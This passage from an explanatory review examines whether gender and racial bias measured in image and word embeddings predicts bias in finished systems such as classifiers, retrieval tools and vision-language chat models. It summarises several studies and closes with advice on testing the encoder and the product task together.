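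score gap = w · (mean embedding of men − mean embedding of women)

Suppose embeddings have two entries, and only the first separates office pictures from home pictures. If the average for men minus the average for women is (0.1, 0), a career test will find a bias. But a layer trained to detect dogs may give the first entry a weight of zero, and then its scores have no gender gap. If the difference is (0, 0.4) instead, the career test may find none. But a layer trained on the decisions of a recruiter who preferred men could give the second entry a weight of 0.5, and men would then score 0.2 higher on average.

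Many developers also fine-tune the encoder itself, retraining it on their own pictures. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested how much of an existing bias survives fine-tuning. They gave a ResNet-50 an extreme gender bias by training it to tell men from women in celebrity photographs. For comparison, they trained three networks to recognise less gendered features, such as hats. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 pictures to recognise each of 11 other features, and compared how often the networks wrongly detected a feature in women and in men.

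The gender-trained network ended up more biased than the most biased of the other three for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven features. Inherited bias was stronger when the new pictures linked a feature closely with one gender, or when the feature was harder to learn than gender. More data reduced the inherited bias, and for bags under the eyes, the difference between the networks disappeared at around 4,096 pictures. Changing the mix of pictures also reduced bias. In one case, raising the share of women among the pictures with a feature from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half and kept performance high.

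Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, which gives fine-tuning the best chance of removing an old bias. Salman, Jain and colleagues found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) that a bias can persist even when the new dataset is free of it. Wang and Russakovsky think their results differ because the earlier study kept some layers fixed.

How much bias remains after fine-tuning also depends on the encoder. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that CLIP and BiT-M, both trained on very large datasets, had the strongest gender associations before fine-tuning and kept the most afterwards. The smaller ResNet-18 mostly took on the associations in the fine-tuning data. Experiments on a small ResNet may therefore overstate how easily fine-tuning can correct a large modern encoder.

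### The warning from language research

Language researchers had already found that embedding bias scores often fail to predict what a finished system does. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made many versions of the same word embeddings, some less biased than the original and some more biased. They computed a WEAT score for each version and trained systems that used it, keeping the embeddings fixed. One system identified whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

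Versions of the embeddings with higher WEAT scores did not consistently produce more biased systems across tasks, languages and embedding methods. The clearest relationship was a moderate correlation for pronouns with word2vec embeddings, and it disappeared with fastText, which builds word embeddings from fragments of words. Even with unmodified embeddings, the direction of the bias depended on the method. The English hate-speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women when it used fastText, but 4 points lower when it used word2vec.

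In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the tests and the tasks had measured different biases. A test that uses words about mathematics and the arts does little to measure whether a system will link "physician" with "he". They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the embeddings, using both the original WEAT lists and words taken from the tasks. The table gives the range of correlations between the WEAT and downstream bias.

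| Task | Original WEAT words | Words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made the WEAT a good predictor of bias in how a system links pronouns to jobs. The experiment's design made this result more likely, because Katô and Miyao varied the bias by moving or rebalancing much the same job words and pronouns that the system then had to link. Even so, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero gave a performance gap of about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, so a low score does not show that a system is unbiased. Matching the words did not help the WEAT predict bias in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet containing a hateful word is not necessarily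 hate speech, so the system has to judge more than single words.

Both studies used simple word embeddings. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested RoBERTa, a language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. One task was to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and another was to detect toxic comments. RoBERTa's associations before fine-tuning, measured from the words it predicted, had correlations of 0.43 and 0.59 with the bias of the finished classifiers.

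Despite those correlations, correcting RoBERTa hardly corrected the classifiers. After Steed and colleagues reduced the associations, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". A version that started from random weights, with no earlier training, had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). For toxic comments, removing the earlier training modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases.

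A common cause explains most of the original correlations. The web text used to train RoBERTa and the biographies used to fine-tune it both describe more male surgeons than female ones, so a model can learn the pattern from either. In a regression, the share of women among an occupation's biographies had a much larger effect than the associations RoBERTa had before fine-tuning. But balancing that share did not help the pre-trained model either, so it must be a proxy for other differences in how the biographies describe men and women.

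*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a model to be less biased on one task can reduce its bias after fine-tuning on another. The amount of later training probably matters too. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* contrasts the weak link between a model's bias before and after fine-tuning with the stronger link it finds when developers adapt models only through prompts, which leave the weights unchanged.

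### Two studies of image-text models

Two studies from 2025 looked for the same link in image-text models and reached very different results.

| | Ghate and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two sizes of CLIP, and BLIP-2 | Ten versions of CLIP |
| Task | Finding matching words or pictures | Answering questions and writing captions |
| Training after the embedding test | None | New layers connecting CLIP to a language model |
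| Each correlation compares | Pictures or phrases within one model | Whole models |
| Correlations | 114, with an average of 0.83 | 28, none significant, the highest 0.61 |

Ghate and colleagues studied retrieval, in which a model finds the texts closest to a picture or the pictures closest to a text. In one experiment, they took 1,000 blended faces from a group, such as Black women, and scored how much closer each face was to 25 positive words than to 25 negative ones. For each face, the model then retrieved the closest 500 of about 20,000 words, and the researchers averaged people's pleasantness ratings of those words. A high correlation between the scores and the average ratings means that faces with lower scores tended to retrieve less pleasant words.

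Of the 114 correlations, 42 come from baseline experiments that tested only valence or only group membership. The four experiments that combined groups with valence had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.91, so the link is strong even without the baselines.

A strong link is unsurprising because the test and the task use the same cosine similarities. The test averages a face's similarities to 50 words, and retrieval sorts 20,000 words by the same measure. If a face moves closer to "cruel", its test score falls and "cruel" moves up its list of results. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not trivial because it varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for written group labels, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men. They attribute the difference to how often texts mention each group. Another possible reason is that the phrases for Asian men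 had similar scores to one another, since a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation.

Each of these correlations also covers items from only one group. They show that a Black woman's face with a low score tends to retrieve unpleasant words, but not how much search results will differ between Black and White women. A developer would have to measure that difference directly.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied systems in which the embedding is only an early step. They first measured how much more often each of 29 versions of CLIP found the right caption for pictures of people of one gender or skin tone than of another. They also sorted the pictures into five groups by content and repeated the measurement in each group.

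A model's rank for gender bias depended heavily on which pictures were used. Across models, the correlation between bias on all the pictures and bias on one group of them was 0.59 for watermarked photographs, 0.29 for music, 0.16 for people walking, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. The fourth least biased model overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a group could contain as few as 100 pictures, few enough for a handful of captions to change a model's rank. Either way, a score from one set of pictures is a poor predictor of a model's bias in a product that will process different ones.

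Ramos and colleagues then chose ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. They connected each one to the same language model and trained only the connecting layers, using the same data and settings. They measured differences in accuracy between groups, as well as stereotyped links between the people in the pictures and the systems' answers or captions. None of the 28 correlations between CLIP's original bias and the bias in the finished systems was significant. The highest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin tone bias in the finished systems.

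Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link. A correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time. But if all 28 true correlations were that strong, several should have been significant. The results are therefore evidence against a link that holds for every measure and task, though one measure might still predict one task.

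Ramos and colleagues think the link is missing because the connecting layers adapt every CLIP model to the same language model, which makes the systems alike. On their measure, the average similarity between the ten models rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the measure compares the models' lists of cosine similarities between pictures. If the new layers make all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, every list will contain numbers close to 1, and the lists will match even if the models treat groups differently.

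The studies are compatible because some of the tasks they tested use the embedding more directly than others. In retrieval, the cosine similarities directly determine the result. In question answering, the embedding passes through new layers and a language model, and the answer also depends on the question and the language model's priors. A system may name the colour of a bus equally well in pictures of men and of women, even if CLIP strongly links men with careers. CLIP stayed unchanged in these systems, so a product can contain biased embeddings without showing a matching bias in its answers.

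### Female associations and male answers

A chat model's answer can even be the opposite of its internal association. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated more than 800 pictures of people of unclear gender, such as faceless figures, in 15 occupations. They showed them to four chat models: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL2.5.

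The internal association was measured from the model's representation of each patch of a picture, converted so that it could be compared with word embeddings. Each patch's score is the share of female words minus the share of male words among the 20 closest to it from a list of 42 gendered words, such as "father" and "wife". The picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches that leaned most strongly either way.

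When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female". The table gives some of the results. The researchers measured the internal association in the middle layers.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce, % | Internal association | "Male" answers from the four models, % |
|---|---|---|---|
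| Firefighter | 5 | Male | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Florist | 66 | Female | 85, 83, 88, 82 |
| Cleaner | 86 | Male | 98, 98, 98, 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | Female | 33, 35, 58, 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | Female | 88, 88, 97, 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | Female | 40, 47, 73, 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | Female | 12, 20, 40, 12 |

Florists and hairdressers are clear mismatches, with a female association but mostly "male" answers. Preschool teachers are a marginal one, since only 53% of the answers across the four models were "male". Marin-Llobet and colleagues found no occupation with a male association and mostly "female" answers.

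The mismatch depends on the layer. For florists and similar occupations, the female association grew until the middle of the network, then fell sharply near the end and sometimes turned male. A test of the final layers would have predicted the answers better. A version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to follow instructions showed a weaker form of the same drop, so instruction training did not create it.

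The internal association affects the answers. Removing the female-male difference from the picture's patches in one middle layer of Qwen2-VL reduced "female" answers for nurses from 65% to 30%. The test used only 20 pictures per occupation, so the count fell from 13 pictures to six. Adding a female direction turned "male" answers into "female" ones, but adding a random direction of the same size did not. The association seems to be one influence on the answer that a stronger tendency to say "male" can outweigh.

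The internal score may also reflect the scene more than the person. A patch showing a bunch of flowers could lie close to "woman" without the model treating the florist as a woman. Changing only a nurse's scrubs, from blue to pink, more than doubled the female association. The pictures could also contain faint male cues, such as broad shoulders, although one person checked them all and removed any with visible signs of gender.

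The middle layers of these models associate florists with women, but the models call florists women less than 20% of the time. In open descriptions, three of the models show almost no gender bias. Each measurement is valid but suits a different product. An image search built on the middle layers could favour women for "florist", while a program that has to fill in a gender field would mostly write "male".

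### Measuring the embedding and the task together

A model that shows little bias on one task can show much more on another. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) compared how often chat models got men's and women's gender wrong. When Phi-3.5-vision and MiniCPM-o 2.6 captioned COCO photographs, each model's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.09 percentage points. When the models had to choose "his" or "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his stethoscope", Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 13 points higher for men, and MiniCPM's was 28 points higher for women. Captions can hide this bias because a caption that says "person" counts as correct.

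Changing the prompt can reverse a bias without any change to the weights. When the prompt included eight example pictures of women with matching phrases, MiniCPM's error rate went from 28 points higher for women to 27 points higher for men. A model that refuses one biased request may also accept another. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) found in *Physiognomy Revisited* that two models refused to say whether a person in a photograph was gay, but often agreed to alter a face to "look gay".

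A tester should start from the decision the product makes. For a tool that suggests job titles for photographs, the association test should use those job titles instead of general career words, and the embedding should come from the layer the tool uses. The tester should then run the same photographs through the finished tool, with its real prompts, examples and cut-offs, so that any disagreement between the two results can't be due to different photographs.

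For each group, the report should give the raw gap and d for the embedding, the error rates or selection rates for the task, and the number of pictures behind each figure. One of the two caption collections that Xiang and colleagues used had 119 pictures per gender, so a single wrong caption moved the gap by 0.84 points. The gap changed direction between the two collections for three of their six models, but in the collection with 119 pictures per gender, each of those gaps amounted to a single caption.

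If the embedding is biased but the task results are not, the developer should still record the bias, because another product may use the same encoder for search. The developer should also repeat the task test after any retraining or change of prompt. If the task results are biased but the embedding is not, the developer should next check the fine-tuning labels, the prompt and the language model. If both are biased, correcting the encoder is worth trying, but the developer will need to run the finished task again to find out whether the correction worked.
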